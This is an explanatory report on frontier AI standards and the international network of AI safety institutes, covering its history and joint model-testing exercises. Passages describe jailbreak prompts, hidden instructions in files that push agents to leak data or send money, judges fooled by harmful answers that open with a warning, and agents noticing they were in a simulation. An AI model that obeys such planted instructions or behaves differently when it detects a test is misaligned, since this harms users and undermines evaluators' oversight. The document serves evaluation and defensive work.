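The United States has started a process standard specifically for frontier models, INCITS 594202x. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help write it. The standard will cover the whole risk management cycle, including cybersecurity and biological threats.

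AI standards covered processes first for practical reasons. Committees could borrow much of the content from other industries, where companies have long kept records, assigned responsibilities and audited themselves. An auditor can check from minutes and documents whether a review took place, without a valid test of the model. Process rules also go out of date slowly, because a rule about who signs off a release still applies when models improve.

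Even so, the details can be unclear. Commitment 8 of the EU Code requires developers to allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret this commitment. It compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. It also turns the measure on responsibilities into a checklist, because that measure needed the most clarification.

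The greater limit is that a developer can follow a good process and still set a bad threshold. Larch's developer could assign all four responsibilities, document every review and pass an audit, and then release a model that breaks into 49% of hospital networks, because the developer's own rule allows it.

| Document | What it mainly fixes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US practices on control incidents | Terms and processes | Published in October 2026; voluntary |
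| NIST AI 800-2 | Methods | Draft of January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Methods | Working draft |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Criteria for methods | In use; developers choose whether to sign |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Processes | In use; developers choose whether to sign |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Processes | Published in 2023; under revision; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Processes | Published in 2023; open to certification |
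| ISO/IEC 23894 | Processes | Published in 2023; guidance only |
| EN 18286 | Processes | Gives presumption of conformity since October 2026, for high-risk systems |
| prEN 18228 (risk management) | Processes | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| INCITS 594202x | Processes | In development |
| Developers' own frameworks | Thresholds | In use; each company can change its own |

### Two companies' thresholds for biological weapons

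None of the standards in the table sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a frontier model. The EU Code requires developers to have criteria for accepting risk but lets them choose the criteria, so in practice the companies set the thresholds.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for biological weapons, and the two look similar. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model "High" if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating known biological or chemical threats. During 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set its threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. Anthropic's threshold also covered nuclear and radiological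 weapons.

These differences can change whether a model crosses a threshold. A model that helps a novice grow a virus but not spread it might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. OpenAI measures help against a 2021 baseline, so the measured help doesn't shrink as freely available models improve. Neither company puts a number on "meaningful" or "significantly". Hong and colleagues roughly estimated from their laboratory trial that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is meaningful. The trial also used the internet of 2025 for comparison, not OpenAI's 2021 baseline, so even a precise result could not have settled the question for OpenAI.

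A threshold also needs a consequence, and companies can change that too. A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Any threshold that binds only one company has this weakness, because that company would have to stop while its rivals carried on. A common threshold with legal force would remove that particular reason for abandoning a pledge to pause.

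Governments may still not want a shared risk threshold soon. How much risk to accept is partly a political choice, and they would have to make it while tests can't reliably distinguish a model just above the threshold from one just below it. Meanwhile, they may apply their own thresholds without publishing them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the US administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Developers can't design tests for criteria they don't know, and the public can't judge whether those criteria are sensible.

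### Who will need standards, and when

Most of the pressure for standards comes from laws, because regulators need criteria for judging compliance. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. If the Commission doubts that an evaluation was adequate, it can currently compare it only with the general criteria in Appendix 3 of the Code or with the developer's own account of what it did.

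Illinois's frontier-model law, SB 315, requires audits from 2028. Until there is an outside standard, auditors can check only whether a company followed its own policy. ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers only one kind of system, and if it is published in mid-2028, the audit requirement will already be in effect. The first auditors will probably have to rely on company policies, process standards and draft guidelines. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, who will need a standard too.

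Federal proposals in the United States take a similar approach. ARI wants the government to hold each developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, summarises a plan OpenAI published in June. Congress would write the rules of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then bar states from having their own. A single federal rule would spare companies from meeting several state ones, but any mistake in the standard behind it would apply to the whole country.

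### Too early or too late

The main argument against early standards is that a test can become outdated while the law still requires it, and the history of AI tests supports this. A regulator would have had good reason to write SWE-bench Verified into a rule in 2024, but within two years its faulty problems and leaked answers had made it a poor measure of the best models. A company can stop using such a test at once, but a regulator may need years to remove it from law, and developers have to keep optimising for it in the meantime.

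A standard can also preserve a gap in how testers evaluate AI. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Suppose two agents each solve 80% of ten tasks on average. One solves the same eight every time, while the other has an 80% chance on each task and so about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of solving a given task five times in a row. They have the same accuracy, but an attacker could depend on the first agent for those eight tasks and on the second for none. If a standard required testers to measure only accuracy, they might never collect the data that would show this difference.

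Opponents also fear that early standards will favour companies that are already large. If the fixed costs of compliance are £2 million a year, they equal 0.02% of revenue for a company with £10 billion and 10% for one with £20 million. Large companies can also afford to send people to the meetings where standards are drafted. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, publicly supported INCITS 594202x at its launch. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs Appia, an initiative that will turn international standards into criteria for third-party assessments. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive AI standard-setting is. Governments also have interests, and NIST (2026) lists US pre-eminence in AI technical standards among its aims.

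This is evidence that incumbents have influence, but not yet that they have used it against smaller rivals. Standards for frontier models would also need incumbents' help, since few others have run such tests at scale. A standard's effect on small developers depends on what it covers. Extensive paperwork is hardest on them, but a free, published test protocol can help, because a newcomer can follow it to show buyers that its model is as safe as a well-known one. The protocol can also help small evaluators that can't afford to design their own.

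The argument against waiting is that, until there is a common method, developers will assess their own models with tests they chose, as Larch's developer did. Brundage et al. (2026) find that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. The developers' practices may also become the standard by default once enough customers and auditors are used to them. Waiting may not produce a better method either, because frontier models change so quickly that the tests may never catch up. The Atlantic Council argues that technical cooperation on evaluation methods and reporting need not wait for political agreement.

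The argument for standardising early is strongest for rules on what to report, how to check an automated marker against human judgement and how to record the model version, because these do little damage if they turn out to be incomplete. The argument for waiting is strongest for fixed sets of tasks and numerical thresholds, which do much more damage because the tasks leak or become too easy, and models then pass a threshold that should have stopped them.

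### Methods with version numbers

A middle course is to publish methods early, mark them as provisional and replace them on a schedule. Standards bodies already do some of this. A technical specification at ISO can later become a full standard. When CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts to skip the final vote, which they called an exceptional and temporary measure, they promised that JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication and deal with comments from the enquiry there. The drawback is that even when a critic is right about a fault, companies apply the faulty version until the next one is published.

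Scores from different versions of a test also can't be compared unless someone works out how they correspond. For example, a test might have 100 tasks, 20 of which are so badly broken that no honest attempt can pass. Model A solves 60 and scores 60%. The second version drops the broken tasks, so A would score 60 out of 80, or 75%. Model B takes only the second version and scores 70%. Anyone comparing the published scores would think B is more capable than A, when it is less capable. If a law set its threshold at 65%, A would be below it on the first version and above it on the second. The publisher therefore has to run several models on both versions, publish both sets of scores and recalculate any threshold that depends on them.

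Laws make this harder when they refer to a particular version. The Official Journal cites EN 18286:2026, so the Commission would have to review a revised text before it gave the same legal protection. EN 18286 took more than eight months to go from enquiry to adoption, and another three months to be cited. That may be tolerable for quality management, but the top score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 percentage points in eight months.

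The standard could avoid this by leaving out the parts that change quickly. It could define terms, reporting and how to validate a test, and refer to a separate list of approved tasks. A technical body could then retire a leaked set of tasks within weeks, without another vote by 35 countries. Companies would need to know in advance what allows the body to retire tasks, such as an audit finding more than a certain share of them broken, or most leading models scoring near the maximum. They would also need a transition period when results from either version of the list are accepted, so that a developer halfway through an evaluation doesn't have to start again.

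Whoever keeps that list would have considerable power over which models pass, so it should be a body that understands the tests and doesn't sell models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes are particularly well placed to contribute to standards because they have technical expertise, government status, an international mandate and the ability to bring others together. It considers three possible groups: the governments that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, those governments plus China, and a group open to the whole world. A smaller group could agree faster, but companies outside its members' markets would have less reason to follow its tests.

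## How the international network was founded and how it works

The governments that designed the Network in 2024 chose a small group without China. They gave it no authority over its members, so its influence on future standards depends on what the members volunteer to do.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute started with £100 million, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Japan, Singapore and the EU AI Office followed in early 2024.

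At first the institutes cooperated in pairs. In April 2024 the United States signed a memorandum with the United Kingdom and, according to the Atlantic Council, agreed with the EU to develop evaluation tools together. The United Kingdom also had partnerships with Canada and France. Ten institutes would need 45 agreements to link every pair, and different pairs could still settle on different methods. CSIS expected a single group to save money and staff time by dividing up the research.

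At a second summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and an intention to promote international standards. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and building evaluations together. The signatories set no deadlines and did not decide who would lead. At the same summit, 16 AI companies promised to take input from governments and institutes when deciding which risks they would consider unmanageable.

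Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the Seoul summit. CSIS thought the US had a practical interest in the Network because the resulting safety practices would mostly affect US companies. The EU AI Office also had until May 2025 to draw up its code of practice for those companies, and the Network gave the US government a direct way to communicate with the Office.

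In September 2024, Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced the initial members: nine countries and the European Union. The countries included Kenya but not Germany or Italy, although both belong to the EU. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) refers loosely to "ten countries", counting the EU as one. The distinction matters because the EU AI Office is the only member that also regulates developers.

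Sources differ on when the Network began. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) dates the launch to the Seoul summit, while NIST dates the founding to November 2024, when the members first met.

### What the members agreed in San Francisco

The US Commerce and State departments hosted that first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members chose four areas of joint work:

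- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with the scientific community, and sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** working towards common best practices, possibly through joint tests and by sharing results from national ones.
- **Guidance:** finding shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** sharing information and tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

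The members committed to little. They only "plan" to do these things, and each of the four areas contains the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". If UK AISI tested Larch and found that it could break into hospital networks, it could tell the other nine members or keep the result to itself. The members did not promise to give each other access to models, run any particular test or accept one another's findings. Some of this caution was probably unavoidable, since CSIS had warned that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models.

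The mission statement omits the Seoul Statement's items on monitoring harms and incidents and on promoting international standards. Monitoring harms and incidents might have given members an early start on a common incident form. Instead of international standards, the mission statement refers to "interoperable principles and best practices", meaning that each country's approach should work with the others'.

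The members also endorsed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which the EU AI Office coordinated with the United Kingdom. The statement sets out six qualities that a risk assessment should have.

An assessment should be actionable. For instance, the assessor might set a risk tolerance in advance and know which mitigation follows if a model exceeds it. It should be transparent about methods and results, with allowances for safety, privacy and commercial secrets. It should be comprehensive, using several methods and considering what happens when many people use the system. It should be multistakeholder, involving outside experts and, where possible, the people who might be harmed. It should also be iterative, repeated as the model and the science change, and reproducible, so that an independent evaluator can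 check it.

By these criteria, Larch's developer did reasonably well on the first point because it set its threshold before the test. It did worse on reproducibility because the outside evaluator used different networks, tools and time limits. But the statement doesn't specify how many networks a test should have, how much time a model should get or how to score its attempts. Members also remain free to "conduct, apply, and adapt" risk assessments as they see fit. The six qualities are useful headings for a future method, but two institutes could respect all of them and still get results that can't be compared.

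Before the meeting, three institutes had run a small joint pilot test on a Meta model. The United States also set up its own taskforce, led by the US AI Safety Institute, to test models for national security risks in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The most sensitive testing therefore stayed under national control from the start.

### The $11 million

The largest sum announced in San Francisco was for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, sound or video. Criminals can use it for fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children. The members' research agenda covered ways of showing where content came from, how well these techniques resist tampering, and safeguards to stop models from producing harmful content.

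NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) gives the total pledged as "more than $11 million". The individual pledges add up to that figure only if you count one year of each annual pledge.

| Donor | Pledge | Amount counted, in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million for the fiscal year | 3.80 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | 3.00 million |
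| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | 1.80 million |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | A$2.2 million a year | 1.42 million |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by developers and philanthropies | $1 million | 1.00 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | 0.25 million |
| Total | | 11.27 million |

With all four years of the Korean pledge, the total would be about $16.7 million. But the American money was for safe and responsible AI in USAID's partner countries, and synthetic content was only one of its uses. Without the American money, the total is about $7.5 million.

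The pledges did not give the Network its own budget. Each donor pledged money for research that fitted the agenda, and governments were to channel most of theirs through their own agencies and programmes. Synthetic content was an easier subject to agree on than dangerous capabilities, because the harm is visible and researchers can study it without early access to unreleased models.

### Tracks, meetings and decisions

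The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) describes the network's three initial working tracks, which covered synthetic content, testing and risk assessment. The testing track was the most ambitious, as its members hoped eventually to reach "complementary testing", in which institutes would divide the work between them. This saves effort only if institutes trust each other's results, so it depends on a common method.

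The US AI Safety Institute was the first chair. The members left other governance questions, including how often to meet, for discussion in San Francisco. CSIS described the arrangement at that time as consensus by default, or opting in to individual projects. It pointed out that consensus builds goodwill but makes it hard to act together, while a rotating chair can be ineffectual and favour whichever country holds the post. CSIS wanted members' influence to depend on how much money, staff and expertise they contributed, which would have favoured the United States and the United Kingdom.

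After San Francisco, the members met in Vancouver in July 2025. By then, the EU AI Office was one of three members that had tested agents' cyber abilities, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The members met in San Diego that December, planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit in early 2026, and gathered in Seoul in July 2026. This schedule is close to the six-monthly meetings that CSIS had recommended. The San Diego and Seoul meetings took place alongside large AI research conferences, whereas the Network's early work was timed around political summits.

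The Network is not based on a treaty, and its founding documents do not create a secretariat, a common fund or a voting rule. It has no power over developers or its own members, so a government can stay out of a project it dislikes without breaking a commitment.

Members also continue to make agreements in pairs. In May 2026, the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on frontier capabilities and allowed for staff exchanges, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* from DSIT, the British science and technology ministry. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) adds coordinated evaluations and work on technical standards. Two governments that trust each other can evidently plan closer cooperation than all ten members have promised.

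### Ten very unequal members

The Network has no staff or money of its own, so it can do only what its members are able to do. In autumn 2024, CSIS found that members' annual budgets were typically around $10 million, with some large exceptions, and that the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff. The table lists that typical budget for Japan and Singapore as a rough guide to their size. The British figures are more recent and come from Минфин's *Король Чарльз собрал лидеров ИИ в Британии* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian financial site that cites the British government.

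| Member | Mandate and host | Money | Staff | Access to models | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests frontier models and researches their risks; part of DSIT | £66 million for 2025/26 | More than 100 technical staff | Early access, by voluntary agreement | None |
| EU AI Office | Regulation, research and support for innovation; part of the European Commission | From the EU budget | About 50 expected in its safety unit (2024) | Through its role as a regulator | Can investigate breaches of the AI Act |
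| Japan | Research, testing and guidance; part of a government agency for information technology | Around $10 million (typical, 2024) | Still hiring in 2024 | Open models, or with the developer's consent | None |
| Singapore | Research, testing and guidance; part of a centre at Nanyang Technological University | Around $10 million (typical, 2024) | Still hiring in 2024 | Open models, or with the developer's consent | None |
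| Kenya | No institute announced by autumn 2024 | None announced | None announced | None announced | None |

UK AISI has far more money than the typical member, and the Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by September 2026. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) mentions UK AISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which let it examine models that most members can't reach. The EU AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks, but in 2024 it expected to have far fewer people for the technical work than UK AISI has now. A shared method would combine British testing experience with European enforcement, but neither body has promised the other that it will adopt one.

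Singapore shows that a small institute can contribute. It built a testing toolkit called Project Moonshot and helped lead the pilot test, which needed no special access because Meta publishes the weights of the model tested.

Kenya's membership is harder to assess. CSIS thought that developing countries might notice risks the others had missed, which is also a reason for the work on inclusion in the network's mission statement. It also warned that members without technical expertise would make cooperation harder, and suggested requiring a minimum level of expertise from future applicants. Kenya and Australia might both have fallen short of that requirement in 2024. Australia had not yet decided whether to create an institute at that point, but it now has one.

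### The new name

On 9 December 2025, after the San Diego meeting, the UK government announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, which means it helps shape the joint work but has no authority over the other members. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes this as a role for 2026, in which the institute would lead the writing of more detailed guidance. The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026.

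The official reason for the new name was that the members' priorities had evolved and that the science of measurement had to keep up with the technology. A day earlier, Hersey and Yoo (2025) had reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that a draft document called the change a "re-focus".

The members' later work fits this explanation. Their publications of February and July 2026 are about how to run and report evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute no longer lists synthetic content among the Network's subjects. The members also left open whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm, although the same governments had said in 2024 that an assessor's estimates of risk should map to real-world harm. Leaving this open can reasonably be defended, since some evaluations, such as those using public benchmarks, aren't meant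 to measure risk. Still, the members' programme is now much narrower than the one they announced in San Francisco.

Another reading is that the members dropped "safety" to keep the United States in the Network, though the evidence for this is circumstantial. The Trump administration had removed the word from the US centre's name in June 2025, and later removed it from the name of a related group of companies and universities. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* calls this a trend away from safety. In its February 2026 statement on the Network, NIST said the United States participates to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The statement does not contain the word "safety", even where it describes the Network's founding. Australia, Canada and Singapore have kept the word in the names of their own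 institutes, so they evidently did not object to it.

The timing also suggests that the United States was not the whole explanation. UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, four months before the US centre changed its own. In October 2024, CSIS had already observed that the summits were moving from safety towards adoption and innovation, which it thought was a more appealing message for politicians.

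Neither the British nor the American announcement links the new name to US membership. The evidence shows that the change suited Washington, but not that Washington demanded it or that the other members feared the US would leave. The two explanations are also compatible. The Trump administration still wanted to do measurement work, so members who hoped to keep the Americans involved and members who just wanted better tests could support the same change.

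### What the 2024 design did for standardisation

The Network started with some of what a standard needs. Signatories of the Seoul Statement committed to making their methods work together, and the joint statement called for assessments that others could reproduce. Leaving decisions about risk to each government was also sensible, because members could agree on how to test Larch without first agreeing on how dangerous it may be. Unlike developers, the institutes have no financial interest in a good score.

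The network's founders did not provide a way to turn an agreement into a standard. They did not decide who would draft a common method, how members would settle disputes over it, or who would update it when its test tasks leaked. They also did not arrange to test closed models together, although most of the models they worry about are closed. Because nine of the ten members do not regulate developers, even a method that all ten supported would not by itself have spared a company from repeating its tests in ten jurisdictions.

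A more demanding agreement would have been harder to sign in the six months between the Seoul and San Francisco meetings, and it might also have been harder to keep. The Network's loose terms make it weak, but they may have helped it survive the change of US government two months after the launch, because the new administration inherited very few obligations.

CSIS had advised the members to explain how their work would relate to that of other bodies, including ISO, but the mission statement does not explain this. Members do not need the Network's approval to seek a formal standard, and those that want one have gone through their national channels, as Singapore did with ISO/IEC 42119-8.

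## What the network has tested and agreed

The members' first joint projects were three testing exercises, whose results they published between November 2024 and July 2025. In each exercise, they cared more about learning how to test models together than about the models' scores. In 2026, they agreed on a list of practices and a guidance document.

| Exercise | Date of results | Leaders | Models | Tasks |
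|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Languages | February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| Agents | July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Two unnamed models in each part | Work with simulated tools in nine languages; hacking exercises |

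The US institute helped lead the pilot, but the reports on the two later exercises list only the other nine members as participants. The United States did send representatives to the July 2025 meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

### One model, three scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot, in which the three institutes each ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The institutes deliberately chose easy tests, knowing that strong models already scored near the top of both. Their technical staff met weekly and wrote down the choices they made.

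For GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples. Yet the US institute measured 96.4%, the UK institute 94.8% and the Singapore institute 89.9%. If the pass mark had been 92%, the model would have passed the US and UK tests but failed Singapore's.

The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together, which revealed a fault that a published score alone would not have. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which reduced its gap with the United States from 6.5 points to 0.2.

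The institutes got different scores on SQuAD2.0 because they had made different choices, not because any of them had made a mistake. The test's F1 score, which runs up to 100, combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gives).

| Institute | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic, no examples | 73.3 |
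| Singapore | Basic, four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning and extra time spent improving the prompt | 82.7 |

The American figure is more useful for judging what a skilled user could get from the model, and the British one for judging casual use. Two institutes therefore have to agree on a test's purpose as well as its questions. The three institutes suggested reporting the spread of scores across different prompts and writing down the method before running the test (preregistration).

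The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the examples of step-by-step reasoning were in English, which may have caused part of the gap.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

The next exercise tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports it in full. The members translated a set of 699 English prompts into nine languages, though some languages received only part of the set, for a total of more than 6,000 translated prompts. The full set included 251 jailbreaks, which tried to override the model's instructions, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable.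 Speakers of each language then judged the answers too, and their verdict overrode the model's when the two differed.

People found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, by no more than about 10 to 15%, but some gaps were much larger. In Japan's own tests, jailbreaks against one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. English did worse than other languages on privacy. Developers therefore can't estimate results in other languages by subtracting a fixed amount from the English result.

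The automated judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, the figure was 5% or less. Japan's institute published enough detail to show how much this matters. It had 400 answers from each model to the same prompts:

| | Acceptable according to the judge | Acceptable according to people |
|---|---|---|
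| Model 1 | 89.8% | 79.8% |
| Model 2 | 97.3% | 92.5% |

The judge accepted 40 of the 81 answers by Model 1 that people found unacceptable, and 19 of the 30 by Model 2. It never rejected an answer that people accepted. An evaluator who relied on the judge alone would have overrated both models and measured a gap of 7.5 points between them instead of nearly 13. Across the languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

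The human verdicts were not fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and a reviewer sometimes changed their own verdict on a second look. Most languages had few reviewers. Japan's institute noted that annotators could see the judge's verdict while they worked. If this influenced them, the true rate of disagreement with the judge is higher than reported.

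Translation changed some of the questions. An English prompt about forging handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it, which sounds harmless. Another prompt involved copying *The Waste Land*, but T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese annotator was assessing the answers. A literal translation can therefore fail to test the intended harm. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each language and culture, although this makes it harder to show that two versions are equally difficult.

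Some models also looked safe because they hadn't understood the prompt. One French prompt contained an encoded question, and the model passed because it decoded the question wrongly. Some Telugu answers were so garbled that the annotator marked them harmless. This is a failure of construct validity, because the safety score partly measures a poor grasp of the language. A later version with better Telugu could score worse on safety even if its developer had not weakened any safeguards.

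### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

In the third exercise, the models acted as agents, using simulated tools such as email and file readers. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, without anyone intending it, for instance by posting a list of tweets without noticing that one contained a password.

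Based on what they learned from the languages exercise, the members used two automated judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts out of the annotators' main worksheet.

The larger of the two agents passed 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one 23%. These figures are lower than those for conversation in the languages exercise, though the models and topics differed. An agent could also fail without doing harm, by refusing a harmless task or, in some tasks, by being unable to operate the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. The pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and Seah and colleagues suggest a separate rate for each kind of task.

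One judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. An institute's choice of judge would have changed the scores it reported for the same behaviour. Both judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. Correcting every score for leniency by the same amount would therefore make the Mandarin results less accurate.

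Many of the problems were mundane. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool, which broke the tool. The simulated search tool for GitHub, a code-sharing site, did not accept search terms that work on the real site. In English, the agents appeared to notice at least seven times that they were in a simulation. Annotators also disagreed about what counts as harm, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

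The results come from one run per model and language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two languages could easily be chance. Seah and colleagues point out that two points correspond to only about three tasks.

### Which settings mattered in the hacking tests

For the cybersecurity part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, changing one setting at a time. The models attempted Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones, with ten attempts at each. The testers used a version of Cybench that the US centre had built, although the United States is not listed as a participant.

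Most of the settings made little difference. The testers found no significant effect when they reworded the agent's instructions or removed one of its tools. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered one model's success but not the other's. That may be because the testers had already used other settings to restrict the second model to likelier words. The choice of test had by far the largest effect, with both models doing much worse on Cybench.

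The tests of different budgets showed that logs can be misleading about whether a model needs more tokens. A model's budget is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that it may process. One model used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but its success rate hardly changed when the testers doubled the budget, because it was using the tokens on unproductive approaches. Both models improved little beyond the first million tokens.

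On Intercode, one model solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 45, so a single attempt at each task would have made the results partly a matter of luck. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the last five increased the cost of testing but added little precision.

In the pilot, by contrast, small differences in set-up had moved scores by five to ten points. The two findings are compatible, because the pilot's gaps came from answer extraction, length limits and heavily reworked prompts, while the hacking tests varied other settings within a moderate range. Experiments like these can help a standard avoid unnecessary rules by identifying settings that hardly affect the score. But two models and two tests are too few to establish which settings those are, and a setting that makes no difference today may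 matter for a stronger model that can use a larger budget productively.

### The consensus of February 2026

On 13 February 2026 the members published what they agreed on after their San Diego meeting. The UK AI Security Institute lists eight practices:

- State the purpose of an evaluation before developing or running it.
- Report methods and choices so that others can, in principle, repeat the work.
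- Match the set-up to the purpose, which may be a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- Check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- Describe each evaluation separately in the report.
- Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- Strengthen validity with estimates of uncertainty and realistic test conditions.
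- Consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

Several of these practices relate to problems the members had met in their own tests. Matching the set-up to the purpose would have explained the three SQuAD2.0 scores, and reading transcripts had exposed the fault in Singapore's maths result.

The eight practices are principles, without numbers or procedures. An American and a British evaluator could follow all of them and still score the same model at 82.7 and 73.3 on SQuAD2.0. Readers could learn why from the evaluators' reports, which is an improvement on two unexplained scores, but a regulator who needs a single figure would still have to choose one. NIST called the consensus preliminary and said it reflected many of the US centre's own efforts, including the draft of NIST AI 800-2.

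Besides the use of risk models, the members left four questions open: what evaluators should prioritise, which information they should share, how flexible a reporting template should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

### The procedure in the July 2026 document

The best-practice document turns some of these principles into steps for third-party evaluators. It draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2 but gives more detail on capability elicitation. Suppose an evaluator plans to use written questions to find out whether Larch could advise a criminal group on breaking into a hospital's network.

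The evaluator first writes down this purpose and the construct, such as "knowledge of how to break into computer networks". In defining the construct, the evaluator also has to state what the test excludes, such as the ability to carry out an attack. If the construct has several parts, such as finding weaknesses and avoiding detection, the evaluator measures each one separately.

To choose a test, the evaluator then surveys existing ones, reads some of the questions, and checks whether they are too easy or too hard for frontier models and whether they may have been in Larch's training data. A human score helps, because it is hard to tell whether 60% is good without knowing what a professional would score.

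The evaluator then sets the protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. This sensibly addresses the SQuAD2.0 problem, but evaluators can still put very different amounts of effort into their prompts.

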